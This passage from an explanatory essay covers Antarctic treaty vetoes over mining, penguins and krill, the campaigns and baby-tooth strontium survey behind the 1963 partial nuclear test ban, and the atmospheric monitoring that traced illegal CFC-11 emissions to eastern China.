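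At their 2023 meeting in Helsinki, governments issued a declaration reaffirming the ban and warning against the myth that it expires. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* objects that such statements make the ban sound immune to political pressure. That warning is fair, since a government can also break a treaty, but the legal barriers to lifting the ban are high.

### The same veto, used against protection

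Campaigners needed only one claimant to refuse in 1989 to stop mining, but any new protection today needs every voting government to agree, and campaigners have not won that agreement at recent meetings.

Britain proposed in 2022 to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species. China replied that the threats needed more research, according to ASOC's *Antarctic meeting fails to protect emperor penguins* (2022). China and Russia blocked agreement again in Milan in 2025. In April 2026 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main international list of threatened species, declared the penguin endangered. The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports the Japanese chairman's account of the treaty meeting in Hiroshima the following month, where China still "strongly opposed" special protection and Russia sided with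 China. He said China accepted that the species was at risk but considered the designation premature and preferred alternatives.

According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, opponents mainly argue that climate change is the chief threat to the penguins and that the treaty system has no mandate over the climate. The institute replies that the plan deals with local pressures that governments can control under the treaty, and that relieving those would give some penguins a better chance. In answering the legal objection this way, the institute also concedes that the designation could do little about melting sea ice.

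Governments other than China and Russia have also resisted new obligations. Treaty members agreed in 2005 on who should pay for environmental emergencies such as oil spills, but twenty years later the rules were not in force. Nine governments had yet to approve them, including Argentina, China, Japan and the United States. In Milan the members gave themselves until 2030 to set a timetable for resuming negotiations on liability. The American delegation also opposed updating a manual on cleaning up old waste, which it called "already burdensome".

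The longest deadlock is over fishing. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), set up under the 1980 convention, has 27 members and also decides by consensus. In 2009 it committed to creating a network of marine reserves around Antarctica. It has created two, the second in 2016. In October 2025 Russia and China vetoed the remaining proposals, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs krill fishing rules* (2025). A year later they blocked a plan by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026).

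Newsinfo.ru's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами* (2026) gives the Russian case, drawing on the state fisheries institute. The institute considers the proposed changes to krill fishing near the peninsula scientifically unfounded because they rest on hypotheses about how fishing affects the ecosystem. It says that a reserve would push ships out of the best grounds between January and April, when catches are highest, and that conservation is often a pretext for closing potential fishing grounds. China proposed its own reserve in another region and asked CCAMLR to redefine reserves as smaller, temporary and possibly open to fishing.

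These objections are partly about evidence, but no amount of evidence would satisfy a government that wants to keep access to the fishing grounds. CCAMLR's rules call for precaution, so its members can act without proof of damage. In *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*, Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024) say the sponsors of the reserves have already made many compromises to meet China's and Russia's concerns.

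The dispute over krill, the small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat, shows why it matters whether a rule continues or lapses when members disagree. Since 1991 CCAMLR has limited the catch in the Atlantic sector to 620,000 tonnes a year. That limit stays in place until members replace it, and in 2026 Norway failed to get it raised. A separate rule from 2009 spread the catch over a wide area, but it had to be renewed. In 2024 China and Russia declined to renew it, so ships could take the whole amount in one place. The fleet reached the limit early in both 2025 and 2026, and the season closed in August. The mining ban, like the catch limit, stays in place until members replace it. The mistaken belief that it expires in 2048 matters because, if it did, one government could end the ban by refusing to renew it.

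Krill fishing is also an established industry, which Antarctic mining never was. Norwegian and Chinese ships take most of the catch, and China's share was 37% in 2025. Protecting the water would cost those fleets money now, whereas nobody had built a mine in Antarctica when governments agreed to give up mining in 1991.

Speaking for the reserves can also be dangerous. Weeks before the 2025 meeting, Russian authorities in Crimea detained Leonid Pshenychnov, a Ukrainian scientist who had long supported the reserves as a member of his country's delegation. According to the conservation group CCC Chile, Ukrainian officials say Russia arrested him because of that work. In Hiroshima, Ukraine demanded his release, and Russia disputed the accusation.

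Campaigners find it hard to put pressure on the governments responsible because the treaty meetings are closed and their reports often attribute objections only to "some parties". *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reported that, after a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, the Hiroshima minutes came out in less than a month. Faster publication helps most in countries where voters can punish a government for what it said. The Chinese and Russian governments do not have to fear losing an election over penguin protection, as Hawke might have feared losing one over mining.

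Some groups have turned to customers instead. After the 2026 meeting, the Bob Brown Foundation and two other organisations renewed their call for a boycott of krill products, which include omega-3 supplements, pet food and feed for fish farms. Bob Brown was one of the five Greens elected in Tasmania nine days before Hawke's announcement. Fishing companies have voluntarily stayed out of some penguin feeding areas since 2019, but they can return at any time.

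## Who ended nuclear testing in the open air?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air in 1963, nine years after fallout from an American bomb led to protests around the world. Most of the protesters wanted an end to all tests, but the three governments kept testing underground. France and China stayed out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and continued testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

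### From a test site to a child's teeth

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive form of strontium. Half of it decays in about 28 years, so it lasts long enough to spread around the world and get into food. Rain washes it onto pasture, cows eat the grass and children drink the milk, a route that Medical Xpress (2009) calls the "milk pathway". The body treats strontium much like calcium, so growing children build it into their bones and teeth. From there, its radiation can reach the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

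Bone slowly renews itself, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it took in while it was forming. Harold Rosenthal, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, used this to link teeth to milk. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, measures strontium-90 in picocuries per gram of calcium, where one picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute. He found a simple relationship:

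strontium in tooth = K × strontium in milk

The value of K depends on the kind of tooth. About 32% of the crown of a front baby tooth forms before birth and 68% afterwards. Before birth the calcium comes from the mother, whose whole diet has about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk has. Her body passes strontium to the child only about 18% as readily as calcium. A bottle-fed baby, by contrast, takes up strontium about 80% as readily as calcium. This gives

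K = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8) ≈ 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63

Rosenthal reports the same value for the teeth he tested. He chose the 80% as a compromise between earlier estimates, so the match is not independent proof. But strontium in teeth rose as strontium in milk rose, and on these figures more than four-fifths of the teeth's strontium came from what the baby drank after birth.

### The people who objected

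On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected about 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but got 15, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American records (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew later died. *I gave my baby tooth to science* reports that more than seven dozen people on two Marshallese atolls received radiation doses high enough to destroy tissue (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021).

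In April, Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. The United States administered the islands on the UN's behalf, and the council that heard the petition let the tests continue. The islanders knew more about the harm than almost anyone, but they could not vote in American elections or withhold anything the United States needed.

That same month India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing while governments negotiated disarmament. Washington found him harder to ignore because India influenced other countries that belonged to neither side in the Cold War. In August 1961 President Kennedy asked his ambassador in Delhi to persuade Nehru that the Soviets were to blame for the lack of a treaty. A few months later India won UN support for a complete ban without the inspections Washington wanted.

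The American chemist Linus Pauling organised scientists against testing. After a speech at Washington University in 1957, he drafted a petition with the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner. By the time he presented it to the UN in January 1958, 9,235 scientists had signed it, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that open-air tests damaged anyone's health, although its internal studies had raised doubts. It had also been secretly collecting human tissue to measure fallout, including samples taken from dead children without their parents' consent.

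The largest American campaign, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984), a history of American attitudes to the bomb, describes a later advertisement in which the childcare expert Benjamin Spock frowns at a small girl over the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to testing. Support for a ban tended to fall when relations with Moscow worsened and recover when they improved. In November 1961, after the United States and the Soviet Union had resumed testing, women in about sixty American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. They became Women Strike for Peace, which lobbied politicians about the strontium in children's milk.

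Nobody could run a campaign like that in the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had to work mostly from inside the system. In 1958 he published an estimate that every megaton exploded in the air would eventually harm thousands of people, through small doses of radiation spread over many generations. In July 1961 he passed a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asking him not to resume testing. Khrushchev told him in front of Sakharov's colleagues to leave politics to the politicians.

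In 1962, by his own account, Sakharov suggested to the minister in charge of the weapons programme that a ban could leave out underground tests. The Americans had already proposed this, but it may have been easier to accept from a Soviet bomb designer. Sakharov's expertise gave him access to the decision-makers and some protection from them, but no way to stop a test.

### Collecting teeth in St. Louis

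In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that governments collect baby teeth and measure their radioactivity, but he expressed no opinion about weapons tests. Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so the teeth falling out in 1958 had formed around 1951, before the first hydrogen bombs. These teeth were the only widespread record of how much radioactive strontium children had absorbed before the largest tests, and families were throwing them away.

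Commoner and other St. Louis scientists had recently set up a Committee for Nuclear Information with local volunteers. In December 1958 the committee started the Baby Tooth Survey under Louise Reiss, a doctor in the city's health department. The US Public Health Service helped pay for the survey. The agency had tested milk from five cities and found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis, but it assured people that drinking such milk for a lifetime would give them only a quarter of the safe exposure. Many physicists objected that there might be no safe level, and regulators have since generally assumed that there is none.

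Volunteers distributed forms through schools, churches and dentists. Parents recorded details such as when the child was born and whether it had been bottle-fed, and each child who gave a tooth received a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Laboratory staff ground up batches of teeth of the same type from children with similar birth dates and diets. They could not test a single tooth accurately, so they could track changes in the average strontium level but could not tell parents about their own child. The survey also could not link strontium to illness.

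Reiss's first results, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), drew on 20,439 teeth and showed that collecting them on a large scale was practical. The measured rise grew as younger children lost their teeth:

| Year published | Births compared | Rise in strontium-90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | late 1951 and late 1954 | threefold |
| 1963 | 1951 and 1957 | sevenfold |
| 1969 | 1950 and 1963 | 20-fold to 80-fold |

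Strontium-90 in the front teeth of bottle-fed children rose threefold, from 0.188 to 0.588 picocuries per gram of calcium. The later multiples vary so much partly because the earliest teeth contained almost no strontium-90, and dividing by such a small number exaggerates small errors.

Parents eventually sent in about 320,000 teeth. Teeth from California held about half as much strontium as those from St. Louis. Teeth from Toronto held somewhat less than those from St. Louis, and a small sample from Texas and New Orleans held somewhat more. The teeth of German children born in the early 1950s held about the same amount as those of children in St. Louis, though Germany was thousands of miles from the test sites.

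Commoner wrote to Pauling that he wanted to publicise the facts about fallout so that people could "decide for themselves" about policy. He had already made up his own mind, since he had helped to draft Pauling's petition a month earlier. But critics of the tooth survey could check its method, and Mangano (2011) notes in *Incisors in the heartland* that tooth studies in six European countries also found sharp increases during the years of testing.

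### Why a complete ban failed

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. That summer scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held one more round of tests, then stopped and began to negotiate in October.

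The agreement among the scientists soon broke down. American analysts studied new underground tests and concluded that telling a small bomb from an earthquake would be much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. But the Americans had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find their mistake.

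Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, also pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. To hide a 10-kiloton bomb, it would have to dig out about a million cubic metres of rock. Several officials thought nobody would do this, but Latter's theory survived close examination. Opponents of a ban, led by the physicist Edward Teller, could therefore say the Soviets might cheat without being caught.

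The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 they proposed about 20 visits a year, or a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size. Suppose there are 100 such tremors, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. The chance that they miss all ten tests is about 10% with 20 visits, and about 73% with the three visits the Soviets offered. Inspectors might have improved those odds by using intelligence reports to choose where to go. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought even a visit to the right place would probably find nothing.

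Khrushchev believed inspectors would be spies. He had some grounds, since President Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev also admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his forces were.

The talks came closest to success in the spring of 1960, but the chance of a deal ended that May when the Soviet Union shot down the U-2. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Its 50-megaton explosion in October was more than three times as powerful as Bravo. The Americans resumed testing underground in September 1961 and in the air in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

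By then better research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than previously thought, and the Americans had lowered their demand to eight to ten inspections a year. In January 1963 Kennedy authorised his officials to accept five. The Soviets would not go above three. Khrushchev said an American negotiator had led him to expect a demand for only two to four, but the negotiator denied this.

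The two sides were only two inspections apart, but agreeing on four would probably not have saved the treaty. They still had to settle what inspectors could do, and conservatives in the US Senate were already attacking Kennedy's terms as too weak.

### Moving the tests underground

In January 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning tests in the air and continuing underground until governments could solve the detection problem. He wanted to keep testing. Secretary of State Dulles thought the proposal politically impossible, because the Soviets would blame the Americans for giving up on a complete ban. Eisenhower nevertheless offered a limited version that April. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961, and in August 1962 they proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water.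 The Soviets rejected all three offers.

The partial ban made inspectors unnecessary because each side could watch for tests from outside the other's territory. American sensors had picked up the sound of the first Soviet explosion of 1961 almost immediately. Negotiators no longer had to agree on how to tell bombs from earthquakes or how many inspections to allow. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban. He confirmed this to the American and British negotiators in Moscow on 15 July, and they finished the text within days.

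Underground testing was the substitute that made this possible. It cost more than testing in the air, but it gave weapons designers much of the same information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. They agreed to support it on four conditions:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
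- continued funding for the weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume testing in the air;
- better monitoring of other countries.

To meet the third condition alone, the United States kept ships, aircraft and staff on standby for thirty years.

Testing increased after the treaty. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period includes almost three years when neither side tested. But the totals for the whole Cold War show the same pattern, with about 700 of roughly 1,030 American tests and 490 of roughly 715 Soviet ones taking place after the treaty. Bernard Feld, a physicist who worked on arms control, called the treaty both an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

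### Did baby teeth persuade Kennedy?

The survey's admirers often say it ended open-air nuclear testing. The St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) claims that the results, together with a rise in childhood cancers, convinced Kennedy to sign the treaty, and The Appendix also says the survey persuaded him.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that the baby tooth survey led to the test ban. Eisenhower offered to ban tests in the air in April 1959, four months after the survey began and more than two years before it published anything. Kennedy made his own offer in September 1961, two months before Reiss's paper appeared, and resumed testing in the air five months after it. The fiftyfold increase that popular accounts often quote cannot have influenced him, because it compares children born in 1950 with children born in 1963, who did not start losing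 their baby teeth until about 1970.

There is some evidence that the survey's results reached Kennedy. Alvarez and Mangano say they were sent to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who discussed them with him. Reiss's son remembered Kennedy telephoning his mother at home. Both stories are plausible, but Mangano runs the organisation that now owns about 100,000 of the teeth, and the son was recalling the call many years later. Kennedy was certainly worried about fallout. Alvarez and Mangano quote a story from a biography by one of his aides, in which he learns that rain brings fallout to the ground, looks out of the window and asks whether it is in the rain outside, but that conversation was not about teeth. Burr and Montford's summaries of 65 declassified documents don't mention the survey, though they chose documents mainly about the negotiations.

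The survey probably had more influence on the Senate. Reiss's husband Eric, also a doctor, described the findings to senators in August 1963, between the treaty's signing in Moscow and the Senate vote. Commoner recalled that parents besieged senators with letters. He thought the parents' knowledge impressed senators more than their fear did, since the parents could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. But he had organised the campaign, so he had an interest in believing it worked. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed, so the letters may have made the vote easier without deciding it.

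### What moved the governments

American officials worried about world opinion throughout the negotiations. In 1954 Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In 1962 Kennedy worried that people might photograph the mushroom cloud from a test in Nevada. Yet he approved the tests, and Khrushchev had resumed his own the year before. Both leaders were willing to offend world opinion when they thought their countries' security required it.

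Public opinion had more effect on the kind of treaty the governments signed, because a partial ban dealt with fallout, which people feared most. Khrushchev told the negotiators in Moscow that a partial ban would satisfy world opinion.

Allies also kept the talks going. Macmillan pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to compromise, and Dulles feared that Britain, Japan and West Germany might turn away from the United States if it refused all arms control. But Macmillan could not get Khrushchev to admit inspectors, and at the end of 1961 he urged Kennedy to appeal personally to Khrushchev, but Kennedy declined.

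The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, often treated as the turning point, frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev and made them more interested in an agreement. But the talks failed again three months later over the same dispute about inspections, which the crisis had not resolved. The crisis helps to explain why the two leaders kept trying.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE's first co-chairman, helped to restart the talks. From 1962 he met Khrushchev several times in secret to try to get past the dispute over the number of inspections. He also influenced Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, which included some of Cousins's own phrases. In it, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and promised not to be the first to resume testing in the air. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. As a private citizen,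 Cousins could explore possible concessions without committing either government, though he could not make any himself. The American and Soviet leaders were also writing to each other privately, so it is hard to separate his effect from theirs.

Kennedy probably wanted a treaty mainly to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China worried him most. The Soviets were more worried about West Germany. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate it.

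A partial ban was poorly suited to this purpose, because a new nuclear power could develop its weapons underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew this but thought the ban "worth a try". Kennedy wanted a complete ban, partly to hold back China, and accepted a partial one because it was all he could get. The Americans had been offering a similar partial ban for four years. The main change in 1963 was that Khrushchev accepted. He was quarrelling with China at the time, and Kennedy had publicly offered him better relations.

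### Cleaner milk and a quieter public

The treaty did what parents had most wanted. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk peaked at an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964, as debris from earlier tests continued to fall. By 1967 it had dropped to about nine. Tooth studies in Europe also found sharp decreases. The St. Louis level then stayed nearly constant for four years, falling more slowly than it would have from radioactive decay alone. Rosenthal took this to mean that new strontium was still arriving. He did not identify the source, but France and China were testing in the air at the time.

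Scientists still disagree about how many people fallout killed. American government studies estimated 11,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The economist Keith Meyers estimated 395,000 to 695,000 excess American deaths from 1951 to 1973, at least 26 times as many. The treaty clearly reduced people's exposure, but the number of lives it saved is very uncertain.

The protest movement shrank almost at once. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. Boyer thinks people saw treaties as progress and felt safer. The tests were also out of sight, with no more pictures of mushroom clouds and much less fallout in the milk. He adds that officials were promoting the peaceful uses of nuclear energy,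 and that nuclear strategy had become too technical for most people to follow.

Some of this relief was reasonable, because war became less likely after 1963. But the campaign had gained much of its support by linking nuclear weapons to children's health. Once that danger receded, its leaders could not give parents an equally personal reason to oppose underground tests in Nevada. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

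### People the treaty did not protect

China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more tests in the air, the last in 1980. France carried out about 50 open-air tests, the first few in Algeria before the treaty and the rest in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. Both governments regarded the treaty as hypocritical because its signatories already had large arsenals and could keep improving them. The treaty did not protect people living downwind of the Chinese and French sites.

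Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973. France refused to appear, but the following year it announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court treated the promise as binding. The lawsuit and protests in the Pacific had made it harder for France to continue testing in the open air, and it could now switch to underground tests, as the superpowers had in 1963. France continued testing under its Polynesian atolls until 1996.

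The treaty also gave little protection to people who lived near underground test sites in the countries that signed it. If gas escaped from a test in Nevada or Soviet Kazakhstan but stayed within the country's borders, the government had not broken the treaty.

The treaty also did nothing for people already exposed. The United States had held its last test in the Marshall Islands in 1958, so the islanders who had petitioned the UN gained little from a ban on future tests. They needed medical care and clean land, which the treaty did not provide. Decades later, American government researchers still expected a "substantial burden" of radiation-related cancer among those who had received the highest doses.

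## Who checks that the promises are kept?

A ban on something invisible is easy to break without anyone noticing. Governments had agreed to end production of CFCs, which destroy ozone, worldwide by 2010. By the mid-2010s somebody had gone back to making one of them, though governments' own reports showed almost no production left. A few scientists found out because they had kept measuring the air. A commons therefore needs advocates after a treaty is signed as well as before, and some of the most useful are people whose job is to keep taking the same measurement.

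### A decline that slowed down

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and about a million tonnes of it remained in old buildings and refrigerators. As this store leaked, less should have escaped each year, and the concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. The NOAA fact sheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) gives the expected fall for 2015 to 2017 as 1.1% a year, but the actual fall was 0.4%.

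Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, worked out how much CFC-11 must have been escaping. Sunlight destroys the gas in the stratosphere, and a molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average, so about 1.7% of the stock disappears each year. Emissions follow from a simple sum:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the stock

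If nobody released any CFC-11, its concentration would fall by 1.7% a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, so emissions must have replaced about half of what sunlight destroyed. The team estimated those emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year. For 2014 to 2016 they estimated 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000, plus or minus 5,000. Governments had reported making less than 500 tonnes a year.

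A change in the winds could also have slowed the fall in CFC-11 concentration, without any new emissions, by carrying less of the gas to the part of the stratosphere where sunlight destroys it. Stephen Montzka, a chemist at NOAA, was still raising that possibility at conferences in 2016. When his team tested it with weather models, they found that changes in the movement of air might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it.

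Two other observations pointed to new emissions. Most CFCs come from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between north and south had grown by half. In the simulations this happened only when emissions rose. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air arriving from eastern Asia in autumn had long carried other industrial gases, such as the refrigerant HCFC-22. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

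Old foam was an unlikely source, because NOAA calculated that the share of stored gas leaking each year would have had to double, from 3.5% to 7%. Demolition should also have released the gas first in rich countries, which used most of it in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Montzka's team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Big Think's *Scientists shocked by massive emissions of a banned, ozone-destroying chemical* reports that Montzka called the finding the most surprising observation of his 27 years of work.

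### Tracing the gas to eastern China

NOAA takes its samples at 12 remote sites, which suit a global average because no factory is near enough to distort the readings. That distance also makes them poor at locating a factory. Two stations much closer to China could locate one better: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island.

Both stations take frequent readings. They record the clean background level when the wind comes off the open ocean, and the level jumps when it comes from an industrial region. A computer model uses weather records to calculate which places the air passed over and how much a tonne released in each place would have raised the reading.

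Suppose there are only two provinces, A and B. On Monday the wind makes the station three times as sensitive to A as to B, and on Tuesday twice as sensitive to B as to A. The station reads 10 units above the background on both days:

Monday: 3A + B = 10

Tuesday: A + 2B = 10

The only answer is that A emits 2 units and B emits 4. Real studies have many squares on the map and thousands of readings, all with errors, so no exact answer exists. Researchers start with a rough guess at the emissions and adjust it until the readings those emissions would have produced come close to the real ones.

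*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. In a plain-language account for Dialogue Earth, the researchers put the region's increase at about 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2017, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. A later paper, *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, puts the region's share of the global increase at around 60%, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

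The measurements could trace the emissions to provinces, but not to an industry or individual companies. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes. The monitoring stations could show how much gas was escaping across the country, which reports on individual firms could not. Together, the reports and measurements made the violation much harder to dismiss.

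Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019). By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 less than in 2014 to 2017 and slightly less than before the increase. Researchers using the same two stations concluded that the ozone layer would probably recover without substantial delay.

Exposure may not be the only reason illegal production fell. Emissions of two related chemicals, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, fell a year or two before those of CFC-11. This suggests that illegal production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, and Montzka's paper did not appear until May 2018. Some producers may have stopped for their own reasons, or because Chinese inspectors reached them before the paper came out. The new foam also remains, and may hold as much as 112,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which will keep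 leaking for years.

### What the stations miss

The violation came to light partly because it happened upwind of two good stations. Gosan mostly picks up emissions from eastern China, and *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* lists India, eastern Europe, Russia and South America among the places that nobody monitors well. The paper estimates that global emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the ingredient of CFC-11 mentioned above, were 38,000 tonnes a year from 2009 to 2016, while estimates for eastern Asia, the United States, western Europe and Australia add up to only 23,000. The two figures might agree within their uncertainties, but up to 15,000 tonnes a year could be coming from places without a suitable station. A secret CFC-11 plant in one of those places would still affect the global average, but scientists would struggle to locate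 it.

China's emissions have since become easier to measure from inside the country. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two sites in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive to emissions from eastern China than Gosan is. These sites could provide better data than any neighbouring country can collect, but a government can close the stations it hosts.

More discrepancies have appeared since 2019. Emissions of HCFC-141b, another chemical used in foam, rose again between 2017 and 2021. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* also draws partly on readings from Gosan. HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, does not harm ozone, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and governments brought it and similar gases under the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The treaty also still allows companies to make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals,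 on the assumption that they will use them up. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs that unreported production of this kind has grown.

Campaigners have adjusted to this kind of problem. In the 1970s they asked shoppers to boycott hairspray, but when governments met in Kigali in November 2026, a Kenyan group speaking for 13 other organisations asked for better reporting of HFC-23, help for customs officers and an end to regional gaps in monitoring. "These threats are invisible, but their harm is not," the group's director said, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Newspaper readers can do little about requests like these, so the groups depend more on delegates who already agree with them.

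### Who pays for the measurements?

The Vienna Convention has a trust fund for ozone research and observations, but the stations that detected the CFC-11 violation ran mainly on national budgets. The main ones belong to NOAA or to the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network that includes the Gosan station.

| Measurements | Who pays | What would be lost without them |
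|---|---|---|
| NOAA's 12 remote sites | The US government, with partners abroad | One of the two main records of the global trend |
| AGAGE stations | NASA, with British and Australian support for some stations | The other record, and much of the ability to locate a source |
| Gosan | South Korea supports the researchers | The best outside view of eastern China |
| Hateruma | Japan's environment ministry, in part | A check on Gosan |
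| Ozone satellites | The United States and Europe, separately | Daily maps of the ozone hole |

American agencies therefore support both records of the global trend. If NOAA stopped sampling, AGAGE could still detect a slowdown like the one after 2012, but nobody could check the finding against a second network. If NASA withdrew as well, other governments would have to keep as much of AGAGE running as they could. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the NOAA research office responsible for this work, but Congress kept it going.

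The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September 2026 that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Satellites can't fully replace those stations, as NASA's team found in 1984 when it needed a ground reading to confirm the ozone hole.

Enforcement inside poorer countries depends on the Multilateral Fund, which helps pay for licensing systems, training and new equipment. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund had a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and that the EIA estimated it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years. According to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of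 CO2* (2026), governments agreed on $695 million in Kigali. If that is right, they cut the fund by 28% while adding to its work.

### Why the ozone hole is a poor alarm

The weather changes the ozone hole far more from one year to the next than any cheat could, so it isn't enough to watch the ozone layer and act if it stops recovering. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it was the seventh largest since 1979, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica.

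The long-term trend is still good. Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A NASA scientist estimated in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak. In 2022, the WMO and UNEP expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA and NOAA now put Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The full version of the next international review is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

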